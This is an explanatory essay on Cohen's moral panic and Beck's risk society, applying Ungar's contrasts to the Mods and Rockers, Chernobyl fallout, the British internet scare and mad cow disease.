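# Moral panic or risk society: explaining concern about nuclear, environmental and AI hazards

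## What are a moral panic and a risk society?

Sociologists use the ideas of moral panic and risk society to explain public alarm. In a moral panic, a society reacts with sudden alarm and hostility to a person, group or condition that it sees as a threat to its values, and the reaction is usually greater than the threat warrants. A risk society is one preoccupied with dangers that its own industry, science and technology produce, such as radiation, chemical pollution and climate change. The first idea developed in British research on delinquency and the press in the late 1960s. The second comes from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, whose book *Risk Society* appeared in German in 1986 and in English in 1992. The two ideas lead to different interpretations of concern about nuclear power, genetically modified crops, climate change and artificial intelligence, but neither establishes whether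 the danger is real.

### The Mods and Rockers

In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), the sociologist Stanley Cohen followed the British reaction to two youth groups distinguished by their clothes and vehicles, the Mods on scooters and the Rockers on motorbikes. At Easter 1964 a crowd of young people went to Clacton, a small resort on England's east coast that had little for them to do. Easter Sunday was the coldest in eighty years. Trade was poor, and a rumour spread that some cafés and bars were refusing to serve the young. Groups scuffled on the pavements and threw stones, others rode noisily up and down on bikes and scooters, people broke windows and wrecked some beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol in the air. Police arrested 97 people and charged 24. About a tenth of those charged were accused of offences involving violence, and another charge was for obtaining an ice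 cream worth sevenpence by fraud.

Cohen described the aftermath using a sequence borrowed from research on floods and tornadoes. A disaster begins with a warning and an impact. Survivors then make an inventory, a first picture of what has hit them, before rescue and repair, which Cohen grouped as the reaction. The weekend at Clacton was the impact. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, identifies the mass media, moral entrepreneurs, the control culture and the public as the four sets of agents in what followed.

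The media produced the inventory. On the Monday, every national newspaper except *The Times* ran a leading report on Clacton, under headlines such as "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". Cohen found three processes in the coverage. The first was exaggeration and distortion. Reporters turned a single overturned boat into "boats", and the word "violence" appeared in headlines above stories in which none had occurred. The second was prediction. Interviewers asked youths about their plans for the next Bank Holiday, so the news covered the next disturbance before it happened. The third was symbolisation, by which the word "Mod", and then the scooter and the fur-collared anorak, came to stand for delinquency. For example, the headline "Mod Dead In Sea" appeared above a story about an accident unrelated to the disturbances.

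The damage was modest. Local authorities estimated it at £513 in Clacton. For the three resorts that had trouble that Whitsun, they estimated £400 in Brighton, £250 in Margate and £100 in Bournemouth. The Clacton figure was a little under a year's take-home pay for one of the young offenders whom researchers surveyed at Margate. Brighton's evening paper blamed the "wild ones" for 8,000 fewer deckchair hirings, but the temperature that day had dropped by 14°F, and the miniature railway had 2,000 more passengers than the year before.

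In the reaction, commentators moved from describing the events to interpreting them. One Brighton MP told Parliament that the town felt as if an earthquake had struck it. Others linked the Mods and Rockers to pregnant schoolgirls, long hair, peace marches and contraceptives in slot machines as parts of one pattern, a theme that Cohen labelled "It's Not Only This". The Mods and Rockers had become folk devils, his term for people whom a moral panic turns into visible symbols of the threat. Alarm also changed what people noticed. Two days after the trouble at Margate, 23 youths came before magistrates in east London for pushing and shouting outside a dance hall, and a newspaper described them as a "Mod crowd". A month or two earlier, a policeman might have dismissed the same incident as horseplay.

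Moral entrepreneurs are people who campaign to have some conduct defined as wrong and governed by rules. Cohen took the term from the American sociologist Howard Becker, and he got to know one such campaigner well, a small hotel owner he called Geoffrey Blake. After disturbances at Easter 1966, Blake wrote to officials, advertised in the local paper, gave radio and television interviews and drew some four hundred people to a public meeting, where the most popular proposal was to bring back the birch. The meeting led to a committee of about thirty, but the campaign did not directly change the law and left almost no organisation behind. The control culture, meaning the police, courts, legislators and officials who act against the folk devil, had more lasting powers, and Parliament passed a measure on criminal damage in direct response to the seaside disturbances.

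The public was calmer than the newspapers. In one of Cohen's samples, made up of people such as headmasters, doctors, councillors and youth workers, just under half saw the behaviour as a threat. About 40 per cent thought the media had exaggerated it, another 41 per cent blamed publicity for part of what had happened, and only six respondents called the coverage accurate. The sample's members had professional knowledge of young people, which may have made them harder to frighten than most, and Cohen warned against generalising from them. Even so, the figures are evidence against the idea that the whole population was in a frenzy.

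Unlike a flood, a group may change its behaviour in response to a hostile reaction, so the comparison is imperfect. Cohen drew on the idea of deviance amplification, in which punishment isolates rule-breakers, who then associate with one another and break more rules, and the authorities punish them again. He had some evidence for it. The important rivalry at Clacton was between Londoners and locals, and the split into Mods and Rockers hardened afterwards, partly because of the publicity. But Critcher notes that amplification is difficult to prove, and in an introduction to the 2002 edition Cohen himself called the link between panics and folk devils the weakest in the book.

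By the early 1970s the Mods and Rockers had all but gone from public attention. From their rise and fall Cohen drew a general pattern, which Critcher divides into six steps:

1. A condition, an episode or a group comes to notice, and people define it as a threat to their society's values and interests.
2. The mass media portray it in stereotypes.
3. Editors, bishops and politicians take up the defence of morality.
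4. Recognised experts offer diagnoses and remedies.
5. Authorities find ways of coping, or more often fall back on old ones.
6. The condition fades from view, or else it gets worse and becomes more visible.

The sequence can stall, as it did after a group of white youths stabbed Stephen Lawrence, a Black eighteen-year-old, to death in London in 1993. In 1999 a judicial inquiry found institutional racism in the police, who had failed to bring the killers to justice. The case received years of publicity and was discussed in strong moral language, yet it never quite became a moral panic. Cohen gave three reasons. A panic needs a suitable enemy, a soft target with little power, but by then people were blaming the police, who could deny or deflect the blame. It also needs a victim with whom most of the public will identify. Finally, it needs agreement that the wrong is, or soon will be, present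 throughout society, and much of the right-wing press flatly rejected that claim.

### Criteria for recognising a moral panic

In 1994, the American sociologist Erich Goode and the Israeli sociologist Nachman Ben-Yehuda listed five attributes by which an observer could recognise a panic, whereas Cohen had described a process. Critcher explains the five as follows.

- **Concern:** people worry more than before about the behaviour of some group, and the worry shows up in opinion polls, media coverage and lobbying.
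- **Hostility:** they come to regard the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- **Consensus:** society as a whole, or at least a sizeable part of it, agrees that the threat is real and serious and that the group is to blame.
- **Disproportion:** the worry exceeds what the objective harm would warrant. Inflated or invented statistics are one sign of this, and so is silence about other things that do as much harm or more.
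- **Volatility:** the panic erupts quickly and subsides quickly, though the same issue may return.

The American campaign over missing children in the 1980s fits the list well. After a stranger abducted and murdered a boy, Adam Walsh, in Florida in 1981, campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children went missing each year. Congress passed laws in 1982 and 1984, and people came to fear the psychopathic stranger. Attention declined from 1985 as journalists attacked the numbers. Adam's murder and other abductions were real, but campaigners had exaggerated the total.

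Cohen wrote in 2002 that calling something a moral panic does not imply that it never happened or that the reaction rests on fantasy. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, likewise allows that the problem behind a panic may be serious, trivial or imaginary. The label does imply that the reaction is out of proportion, and critics have asked who is entitled to judge that. Cohen replied with an invented case. If there are about 200 false asylum claims a year, counting them is enough to show that talk of a country flooded with bogus asylum seekers is out of proportion. Counting helps less when the dispute is over how wicked the conduct is. Garland concedes that in such disputes a sociologist who says "panic" may merely be refusing to share other people's moral view.

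Garland also thought that the five criteria left out two essential parts of the original idea. One is a moral dimension, especially the soul-searching that goes with these episodes, and the other is the belief that the conduct is a symptom of some wider decline. He illustrates both with the reaction to a run of fatal shootings in London in early 2007. A Conservative spokesman, Alan Duncan, declared that Britain needed to be "recivilized" and listed its binge drinkers, its burglaries and its shortage of organ donors. The prime minister, Tony Blair, tried to counter this argument by insisting that the killings were not a metaphor for the state of British society. Garland's two additions narrow the concept considerably. He would not count a crowd's reaction as a moral panic in the full sense unless the crowd feared for an established way of life, even if it was frightened, angry and wrong about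 the numbers.

### Beck's risk society

Beck started from the unintended harms that come with prosperity. *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?* (Mythen, 2005), a critical study of the theory, sets out the three historical periods in Beck's theory. Before industry, people faced mainly natural hazards such as drought and earthquakes, which they blamed on gods, demons or nature. Industrial society added human-made dangers, such as smoking and accidents at work, which regulators learned to reduce. From the mid-1970s, in Beck's account, these were overtaken by side effects of the pursuit of progress: nuclear accidents, chemical and genetic technologies, and environmental damage. Political argument then shifted from who should get "goods", such as income, housing and health care, to how to avoid "bads". Beck's motto for the first kind of politics was "I am hungry!" and for the second "I am afraid!"

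People cannot see or taste many of the newer dangers, such as radiation or traces of pesticide, so they learn of them from instruments and from people trained to read them. This leaves them dependent on the sciences that helped to produce the dangers, and on experts who often disagree. The dangers also cross borders and social classes. Money protects a family from hunger more reliably than from bad air, which is why Beck wrote that "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". The dangers are also hard to insure. Insurers set premiums from the record of past losses, but a new technology has hardly any record, and its worst accident might cost more than any insurer could pay.

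Mythen accepts only part of this. He argues that risks still fall unevenly and that old inequalities have worsened, and he criticises Beck for inferring what people fear from a few catastrophes without asking them. Psychologists who did ask found that people rate nuclear technology and chemical warfare as highly dangerous and tolerate smoking and drinking more easily. This gives some support to Beck's account of what people dread, but it does not show that such dread has displaced concern about wages and housing.

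The British sociologist Anthony Giddens developed the related idea of manufactured risk. A manufactured risk is created by human knowledge and technology, and there is little past experience from which to estimate it. Suppose twenty chemical plants discharge the same new solvent into a river that runs through three countries, with seven plants in each of the first two countries and six in the third. Each plant's permit lets it raise the solvent's concentration in the river by one tenth of the level at which toxicologists expect harm. Each country's regulator adds up only its own permits and gets six or seven tenths of that level, but at the mouth of the river the total is twice that level. If the solvent causes an illness that takes thirty years to appear, and the plants opened ten years ago, doctors and insurers have no cases to count, so the risk is manufactured in Giddens's sense.

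If someone downstream asks who is to blame, every firm can produce a valid permit, every regulator can show that its calculations were right, and the toxicologists can defend the threshold they set. A court will find that no single discharge was enough to cause the harm. Beck calls this organised irresponsibility, meaning that institutions jointly produce a danger and none can be held to account for it. Mythen describes the usual official response as a mixture of denial, obfuscation and feigned assurances. A moral entrepreneur would have a hard time here because there is no group like the Mods or Rockers to blame.

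Waiting for proof would mean waiting another twenty years, and the precautionary principle addresses this problem. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. People sometimes read the rule too broadly. It applies only to threats this serious, requires only cost-effective measures, and doesn't specify what those measures should be. Under this rule, the three countries on the river can't use a lack of full certainty as a reason to leave the permits unchanged.

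Cohen wanted to explain the outcry in 1964 over young people fighting at English resorts. They had fought there for years, and in 1958 the police at Southend had to call for outside help when rival groups battled on the pier, so the behaviour alone could not account for the reaction. He therefore studied the people who reported, judged and punished the behaviour, and what they felt they were defending. Beck wanted to explain why institutions that had made rich countries wealthier lost the public's confidence through the side effects of their own success, and why the resulting fears so seldom settle on a culprit. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar later based his contrast between the two theories on this difference.

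## Why did Ungar argue that nuclear and environmental fears are not moral panics?

Sheldon Ungar, a sociologist at the University of Toronto, applied the idea of moral panic to nuclear weapons before he argued for limits on it. In *The Rise and Fall of Nuclearism*, he argued that panics prepared the way for large American arms build-ups and allowed the military-industrial complex to grow. He attributed the stop-and-start pace of the arms race to people swinging between worship of the bomb as a source of salvation and dread of it, with images of vaporised cities and the end of civilisation. He also found that when elites tried to stage a panic, the attempt usually failed or backfired.

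The "missile gap" was a nuclear fear that fits the concept of moral panic. In the late 1950s, American politicians and journalists warned that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles faster than the United States. The alarm had an enemy and helped people who wanted larger military budgets. It was also false. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles and was well behind. *The Missile Gap* (2015), a Virginia Tech dissertation, set out to test how far the whole American build-up rested on a moral panic that presidents and the media had encouraged to make the spending acceptable.

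In *Moral panic versus the risk society*, published in the *British Journal of Sociology*, Ungar (2001) argued that social anxiety had gathered around new subjects, among them nuclear power, chemicals, the environment and disease, and that the questions sociologists asked about moral panics were of little use in studying them. He argued that the new fears work differently from the old ones, so a sociologist who looks for a folk devil and an exaggerated threat will miss most of what is happening. He did not claim that the new fears were better founded.

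### The contrasts

Cavanagh (2007), in *Taxonomies of anxiety*, credits Ungar with the first systematic account of the differences, and describes each before testing them on British fears about the internet. The table summarizes them, using "risk alarm" to mean the kind of concern Beck described. The last row comes from Critcher's summary of the same article.

| Contrast | Moral panic | Risk alarm |
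|---|---|---|
| Blame | Settles on a folk devil | Passes between institutions and often lands on the powerful |
| Source | Officials, editors and moral entrepreneurs | Movements, scientists and accidents |
| Knowledge | A few familiar moral threats | Scientific disputes that nobody can soon settle |
| Proportion | An observer can compare the claims with the facts | The harm lies in the future and has no agreed measure |
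| Control | Police, courts and legislators gain authority | Authorities have to defend their own conduct |
| Reach and remedy | Local, with a remedy that looks workable | Global, with no definitive solution |

Ungar's argument rests mainly on blame. In a moral panic, people can punish the group cast as the folk devil, and by doing so they affirm the rules it broke. Ungar thought that a risk alarm has no such fixed target. Instead, institutions and individuals pass the blame among themselves until it settles on the routine practices of some large organisation rather than on a deviant individual. He called this process "foraging" and also "roulette", which conveys how hard it is to predict at the start where the blame will settle.

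Even sociologists who defend the concept of moral panic accept part of Ungar's argument. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, rejects Cohen's comparison of panics with floods and earthquakes because a natural disaster does not usually have a folk devil. Looters may turn up, or an official may have failed to pass on a warning, but they did not cause the flood. A reactor accident is different again because people designed, licensed and ran the reactor. Blame could fall on many of them, most of whom are respectable.

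The contrast over sources is weaker. It fits one British tradition well, in which officials first define a problem and reporters, who depend on officials for news, repeat that definition. But Goode and Ben-Yehuda considered three possible origins for a panic: widespread feeling at the grass roots, campaigns by interest groups, and deliberate engineering by an elite. According to Critcher, they thought elites marginal and traced the most effective panics to grassroots feeling combined with middle-class agitation. Rohloff and Wright (2010), in *Moral Panic and Social Theory*, add that none of the three origins is enough by itself, since worry at the grass roots still needs somebody to intensify and direct it. Ungar's finding that elites mostly failed to produce panics about the arms race is consistent with this. An alarm that starts at the grass roots could therefore be either a moral panic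 or a risk society concern.

Ungar argued that moral panics draw on a small stock of threats that people already recognise, such as violence, drugs and sexual danger. People can tell that a fight on a beach is wrong without measuring anything. Experts in a moral panic mainly diagnose the offenders and propose a cure. In a risk alarm, they argue over whether a danger exists, how large it is and who is exposed, and the evidence may support several answers for decades.

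The contrast over control follows from the others. When the threat is a group of teenagers, the police and the courts are the remedy. With nuclear power, one of Ungar's examples, much of the public was hostile to the officials and companies who would normally have told reporters what the problem was, and this made it harder for those officials and companies to steer the discussion.

### Chernobyl

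On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine during a test of its safety equipment. The Soviet government said nothing in public for two days. On 28 April radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres away, and technicians there worked out that the contamination had come from outside the plant. Moscow announced the accident that evening. Plant workers had raised the first international alarm while the responsible officials were trying to keep the news quiet. This was nearly the reverse of Clacton, where newspapers, police and politicians had all been eager to describe what had happened.

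Between 1986 and 1992, blame for the Chernobyl accident shifted much as Ungar's account would lead one to expect, from the operators to the reactor's designers, the regulators and the Soviet state. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet officials mainly blamed the operators, who had broken operating rules during the test. The following year a court sentenced the station's director, chief engineer and deputy chief engineer to ten years each in a labour camp. If the blame had stopped there, these three could have served as folk devils. In 1992, however, the expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency on safety revised its earlier account. It gave much more weight to poor safety practice throughout the Soviet nuclear industry and to the reactor's design, in which lowering the control rods to shut it down could briefly increase the power.

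People in countries under the fallout also looked for someone to blame. According to the Norwegian University of Life Sciences (2026), Britain had its own nuclear power stations, and early official messages played down the risk and said there would be no effect on health or food production. But in June 1986 the government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales, expecting the restrictions to last three weeks. Scientists had assumed that radioactive caesium would bind to clay in the soil, as it does in the lowlands, but grass in the peaty hill soil kept taking it up. The last restrictions ended only in 2012. As official statements contradicted one another, farmers' doubts turned into distrust, and some in Cumbria began to ask how much of the caesium had come from the nearby nuclear site at Sellafield.

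People argued about soil chemistry and whether ministers had known what they were talking about, and no one needed to think that the farmers, or anyone else, had behaved immorally. The state did use its powers, but it restricted people who had done nothing wrong, and each extension of the restrictions reminded them that the first forecast had failed. Chernobyl fits the right-hand column of the table well on blame, knowledge and control. It fits less well on source, because governments and their laboratories supplied most of the measurements behind both the alarm and the reassurance.

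It is also a favourable case for Ungar. An accident forces institutions to account for themselves and reveals faults that might otherwise not have become public. When a power station has run for thirty years without trouble, its opponents have nothing comparable to expose and may have to rely more on warnings.

### What sociologists should study instead of exaggeration

A sociologist studying a moral panic usually compares what was claimed with what was true, then explains the gap. Critcher, following Cohen, regards the ability to assess claims as a core function of social science. Ungar thought this method had little to offer on hazards whose true size nobody knew. He proposed instead to study what happens when an accident exposes failings that institutions had kept hidden. Whether or not the danger turns out to be large, a researcher can record who shifts blame to whom, which claims get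 a hearing, whom the public comes to see as the villain, and how ideas of what is safe change.

Others had been moving in the same direction. In *Public Responses to Technological Risks*, Freudenburg and Pastor saw particular promise in research that went beyond what individuals think about a risk and examined the behaviour and interests of the institutions entrusted with managing it. Boris Segerståhl introduced a volume of papers on how authorities, the media and decision-makers in different European countries had responded to Chernobyl. It includes questions that a sociologist who shared Ungar's views would ask, such as why governments facing the same radioactive cloud gave their citizens different advice.

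This approach avoids an old weakness in research on moral panics. Rohloff and Wright object that a study designed to expose an overreaction assumes there was one before examining the evidence. Sean Hier, a Canadian sociologist, links Ungar to a further problem, the difficulty of measuring the reaction itself. One definition he examines requires sudden concern and hostility in "a significant segment of society", but gives no minimum size for that segment and no point at which many worried people become a collective panic. If there is no agreement on the size of either the reaction or the threat, researchers can say little about whether the reaction is disproportionate.

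Hier thought the two kinds of alarm were less separate than Ungar did, and expected a risk society to produce more moral panics. Ungar's own programme also has a drawback, because a sociologist who records only how blame shifts, without asking whether people were right to be afraid, leaves out the question most of those people would want answered.

### Can anyone say that fear of a future harm is excessive?

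Ungar gave up the question of whether a reaction is disproportionate because answering it requires comparing the reaction with the threat. In a risk alarm, the threat is a harm that has not happened yet and may never happen, so nobody can check its size or show that the reaction exceeds it.

Cavanagh separates two ideas in this argument. The first is about knowledge, and holds that claims about future harm cannot be verified. The second is about what a risk is. On a view she takes from Beck, a risk exists only in the interval between trust and disaster, and only through public discussion, so there is no independent fact for the discussion to exaggerate. This second idea is much harder to accept. Caesium was in the hill grass before any minister or reporter mentioned it, and the control rods were faulty while almost everyone who lived near the station trusted it. Public discussion determined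 when these hazards became a political problem, which matters to sociologists, but it did not create them.

The first idea is sound, as the dispute over Chernobyl's death toll shows. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and the three most affected governments estimated that up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people might eventually die from the radiation. Greenpeace published an estimate of about 93,000 the next year. The total depends largely on whether it includes the very large number of people who received very small doses. Radiation-protection bodies generally assume that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, by about 5 percentage points per sievert. If fallout gave each of 100 million people an extra millisievert, which is less than half of what an average person receives from natural sources in a year, then on that assumption each would run an extra risk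 of 1 in 20,000, and 5,000 would die. If doses this small do no harm, none would. Around 20 million of the 100 million would die of cancer in any case, so nobody could detect the extra 5,000 by counting deaths.

Science cannot settle this question now and may never be able to, but it can still rule out many estimates of the harm. Neither assumption leads to 10 million deaths, so someone who predicted that many would be exaggerating at least two thousandfold, whether the right number is 5,000 or zero.

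Goode accused a different set of critics of inconsistency because they argued both that nobody could measure disproportion and that American alarm about LSD in the 1960s was proportionate to the danger. The same objection applies to anyone who uses Ungar's argument to defend a particular fear. If the threat cannot be measured, nobody is entitled to call the fear excessive or justified, or to accuse the authorities of complacency.

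Most people would call the level of concern about a hazard disproportionate in at least one case. According to the Norwegian University of Life Sciences, the dominant belief in Japan before the Fukushima accident of 2011 was that a serious nuclear accident was impossible, and this belief shaped the country's emergency planning. People could have seen the mistake before the tsunami, because the belief left no room for error and a reactor had already exploded at Chernobyl. If we can show in advance that having no concern is too little, it is hard to see why we could never show that some level of concern is too much.

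How well an observer can show that concern is disproportionate depends on the kind of evidence. Slačálek (2018), in *Morální panika a její kritici* ("Moral panic and its critics"), lists five signs of disproportion that Goode and Ben-Yehuda proposed: campaigners inflate figures, they warn of a threat that does not exist, rumours spread, one danger gets far more attention than another that does comparable harm, and the same problem provokes a much stronger reaction at one time than at another. The second sign is no help with a future hazard, because whether the threat exists is in dispute. The other signs are still of some use. If concern about a hazard doubles in a year without any new knowledge about it, the increase needs explaining, however serious the hazard turns out to be. The increase may still be reasonable, for example if people had been ignoring the danger until then.

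Fears about the future also rest on claims about the present that can be checked. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a report that LSD damaged chromosomes, and the news spread across the United States. Goode considers the research shoddy and says that any responsible reporter could have telephoned an expert to ask about its methods. A detailed refutation appeared in 1971 but received far less coverage. Readers in 1967 could not have known how users' children would turn out, but a competent scientist could have told them that the study was no reason for alarm.

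Some of Goode's clues are much less reliable. He treats words such as "unprecedented", "terrifying" and "invaded" as hints that people are more afraid than the facts justify. But "unprecedented" and "terrifying" would have been fair descriptions in the villages around Chernobyl in May 1986. Strong language is weak evidence of exaggeration when the possible harm is extreme, and here Ungar was right that a tool made for one kind of alarm may mislead when applied to another.

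Slačálek concludes that science cannot determine what reaction is proportionate. This is true if it means that no measurement yields the one correct amount of fear. Two people can agree that a risk is 1 in 20,000 and disagree about how much it should trouble them, because one minds that a company imposed it on her without asking. But the same is true of a moral panic. No one can work out from the cost of the damage at Clacton how upset to be about a wrecked beach hut. The two columns of the table differ in degree, because in a moral panic an observer can usually find out what happened, while in a risk alarm the observer often has only a range of estimates of what might happen.

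A range of risk estimates is sometimes enough to judge whether a response is reasonable. If a reactor accident would cost £100 billion, and competent engineers' estimates of its probability over the plant's life range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected loss is between £10 million and £1 billion. A new valve that would remove the danger is worth fitting at £5 million even on the most optimistic estimate. At £5 billion, it costs more than the expected loss even on the most pessimistic estimate, although someone especially averse to catastrophe might still want it. At £100 million, the answer depends on which engineers are right, so a sociologist has no grounds for calling either the people who demand the valve or the people who refuse it unreasonable.

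## Do actual scares divide cleanly into panics and risk anxieties?

Cavanagh tested Ungar's general contrasts on a single scare, the fears about the internet that spread in Britain between 1995 and 2000, to see whether they would classify it as a moral panic or a risk anxiety. She used press coverage, mostly articles and headlines from national newspapers. The papers promised that the internet would bring new forms of community and politics. They also warned that it would expose children to pornography and paedophiles, prove addictive, weaken marriages and communities, and teach people to hot-wire cars and make bombs. She concentrated on paedophilia and pornography, and checked the coverage against four criteria: blame, the source of the alarm, the kind of knowledge people appealed to, and disproportion.

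### The internet scare

The paedophile in the chatroom was plainly a folk devil, familiar even to children. Burn and Willet (2004) studied pupils on Educaunet, a programme about online risks. The programme played down paedophilia, but 70 per cent of the 11–12 and 14–15 year olds still named it as a danger of the internet. Newspapers, however, spread the blame much further. In August 1996 the *Observer* launched a "Campaign to Clean Up the Internet" and singled out a director of an internet access company and a man whose service hid its users' identities as links in an international paedophile chain. Four days later the *Telegraph* blamed the Netherlands and Sweden for permitting child pornography, and told political leaders that their moral responsibilities did not end at their borders.

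In Ungar's scheme, blame either settles on a folk devil or passes between institutions. Cavanagh found that in this scare the folk devil helped to start blame passing between institutions. The press tended to portray the paedophile as ill rather than evil, a kind of natural hazard, and readers who see an offender that way start to ask who should have kept him away from children. She saw the same pattern after the Soham murders of 2002, when a public inquiry examined how the killer had got his job as a school caretaker.

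The source of the alarm changed over time, starting with journalists. An early feature in the *Telegraph*, headed "An electronic sink of depravity", responded to the American politician Newt Gingrich's widely reported enthusiasm for the new technology. From 1995 to early 1997, ministers and police officers featured heavily, as arrests for new internet crimes produced many stories. The sociologist Jock Young described this loop in 1971 in his work on marijuana smokers. Press indignation leads the police to make more arrests, and the higher arrest figures then alarm the press. Pressure groups became prominent later. In the summer of 2000, the *News of the World* campaigned to name convicted paedophiles, and members of the public formed groups to demand a law requiring the police to reveal the offenders' identities.

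Until early 1997, journalists and officials led the alarm, as in Ungar's moral panics. From 2000, it looked more like a popular movement, but this later phase is not a clear example of grassroots feeling, because a tabloid did much of the organising. Cavanagh also counts Internet Watch among the pressure groups, although internet companies had set it up in 1996 after the police threatened to act against them.

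The experts were also mixed. Children's charities and the Church of England spoke alongside programmers, service providers and academics, and reporters asked moral commentators about technical matters and technical experts about moral ones. Reports combined emotive language with risk statistics. In 2003, the *Independent* reported that one in five children aged nine to 16 had used a chatroom and that one in ten had met somebody in person after an online encounter. Cavanagh regards such figures as rhetoric in the form of a risk assessment. The *Independent*'s sentence, as she quotes it, doesn't make clear whether the tenth is of all children or only of those who used chatrooms, a difference between 100 and 20 children in every 1,000. The tenth may also include children who met other children.

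Ungar had set disproportion aside for risk alarms because they concern the future, and coverage of the internet also made many predictions. In August 1997 the *Guardian* ran the headline "Internet 'creating computer junkies'", which was alarming because it raised the prospect of a nation of addicts. People who found the internet dull could not use that experience to refute such stories, because the stories were about what the internet would become. But Cohen had found prediction in moral panics too, as in the talk of the next Bank Holiday. To keep their support, moral entrepreneurs need to say that the problem is getting worse without admitting that their remedies have failed. Cavanagh concluded that in practice the predictions in moral panics and those in risk alarms are almost impossible to tell apart.

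That is true of the headlines, but less true of how easily they can be checked afterwards. A forecast of fighting next Bank Holiday gives a date and a place, so by the Tuesday everyone knows whether it was right. A forecast of a nation of addicts is harder to check, because it has no date and there is no agreed definition of an addict. Where newspapers make a prediction specific enough to check, an observer can ask whether the alarm was disproportionate, whichever kind it is.

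### Panic and risk as framings

Cavanagh concluded that panic and risk are selective framings of social anxieties, so one cannot simply replace the other. A frame is a choice about what to present as the problem, its cause, who is at fault and what should be done. In June 2000 the *Telegraph* reported that ministers believed the anonymity of computers was tempting ordinary people to look at child pornography out of curiosity, and that these people then became hooked on more extreme material. The subject is a familiar sexual wrong, but the explanation resembles an account of toxic exposure, in which contact with a new technology harms a previously healthy person. The same crimes could have been presented as the work of wicked men who happened to own computers, which would have suggested prison rather than changes to the technology.

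She expected technical framings to outlast moral ones, mainly because a technical problem invites a technical solution, which then creates new problems. Suppose a school installs software to block pornography. The software records every attempt to reach a blocked page, giving the school evidence of a problem it could not see before, which seems to justify both the original worry and the purchase. Parents then begin to ask whether it is right to spy on pupils, and whether pupils know how to switch the software off. She added that technical fears spread easily between countries, and that people learn about dangers in the media from the media.

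The feedback is plausible, but she did not measure how long any framing lasted. She also points out that people have feared the effects of new media since the printing press. That history fits moral panics at least as well, because moral panics are volatile, and over several centuries volatile concern would appear as a long series of brief alarms, each about a different medium.

The study also warrants caution because it covers only one technology in one country. It quotes articles to illustrate its points but doesn't report how many the author read or how many fitted each description, so a reader can tell that both patterns occurred but not how common each was. Several of the quotations, including the chatroom figures, come from 2002 to 2004, after the period she set out to study. She attributes the headline "Killed by the Internet" to the *Daily Mail*, but Hodder Education Magazines' *Young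 people risk and cybercrime* places it in the *Daily Mirror* of 5 February 2004. The choice of case matters more than these slips. Sexual danger to children is one of the most familiar themes of moral panics, and the internet was a new technology whose effects nobody knew, so a scare that combined them was always likely to show both patterns.

Newspapers are also an uncertain guide to what the public felt. In Britain some people feared that radiation from mobile phones and masts might damage their health, and the sociologist Adam Burgess argued that the government's precautions were a concession to irrational anxiety. Jeremy Collins looked for that anxiety in *Mothers and Mobile Phone Mast Risks*. He held four group discussions with 19 mothers at a school where alarm seemed especially likely, because a campaign against a nearby mast had failed there in 2002. The women were ambivalent. They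 talked mostly about handsets, weighed the possible harm against the safety of having a phone if the car broke down, and treated the matter as a personal choice. One said she had read of children being mugged for their phones but never of anyone dying of cancer from one. Nineteen people cannot represent a country, but the discussions show that a public controversy can cause little alarm among the people it supposedly frightens.

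### Mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a harder test because the scare concerned a physical hazard with no obvious villain. *Mad Cows, Modern Plagues and Superbugs* (Washer, 2010) tells its history, drawing partly on three samples of British newspaper coverage from 1986 to 1996 that Washer had analysed in *Representations of mad cow disease*. In April 1985 a cow on a farm in southeast England became aggressive and lost its coordination. A government committee concluded that cattle had caught the disease from feed made of the remains of sheep and cattle, and ministers banned such feed in 1988. They insisted for years that beef was safe to eat, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, fed a burger to his four-year-old daughter in front of photographers. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that BSE was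 probably linked to a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, which had appeared in young people.

Washer calls BSE a model risk society issue. The description fits because infected beef looked and smelled like any other beef, so shoppers depended on experts, whose forecasts of human cases ranged from fewer than 100 to several million. By August 2009 doctors had confirmed 214 cases worldwide, close to the bottom of that range. Nobody could have known this in 1996, so the low figure does not show that people who gave up beef that spring were foolish.

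Blame also shifted as Ungar would expect. The government blamed Europe for the collapse of the beef industry, because other European states had banned British beef. Critics at home blamed the government and its close ties with farmers, and many people abroad blamed the British for eating badly. *Mad Cows & British Politicians* (2002), a study of the parliamentary debates of 1996, found that they centred on who was at fault for the crisis.

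Yet much of the language was typical of a moral panic. Newspapers described the disease in almost biblical terms, as a punishment for unnatural farming that had broken a taboo by turning cows into cannibals. They set pictures of staggering cattle beside descriptions of the young patients' decline, as if the patients were turning into animals. The blame fell on "modern" farming in particular, although British farmers had been feeding meat and bone meal to animals since at least the 1920s. With BSE, the symbol of a society that had gone wrong was a way of producing food rather than a folk devil like the Mods or the chatroom paedophile. This is close to the sense of wider decline that Garland considered essential to a moral panic.

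It would help to know how often the two kinds of language appeared together. *The BSE and CJD crisis in the press* (Bauer, Howard and colleagues, 2006), a chapter of the World Health Organization volume *Health, Hazards and Public Debate*, shows how a researcher might find out. Bauer, Howard and colleagues counted articles on BSE in Britain, Germany, Italy and Finland to measure attention to the issue, and compared how common different definitions of it were, such as a matter of national identity, of trust or of industrial food production. This method can reveal a change in framing that a selection of striking quotations might miss or falsely suggest.

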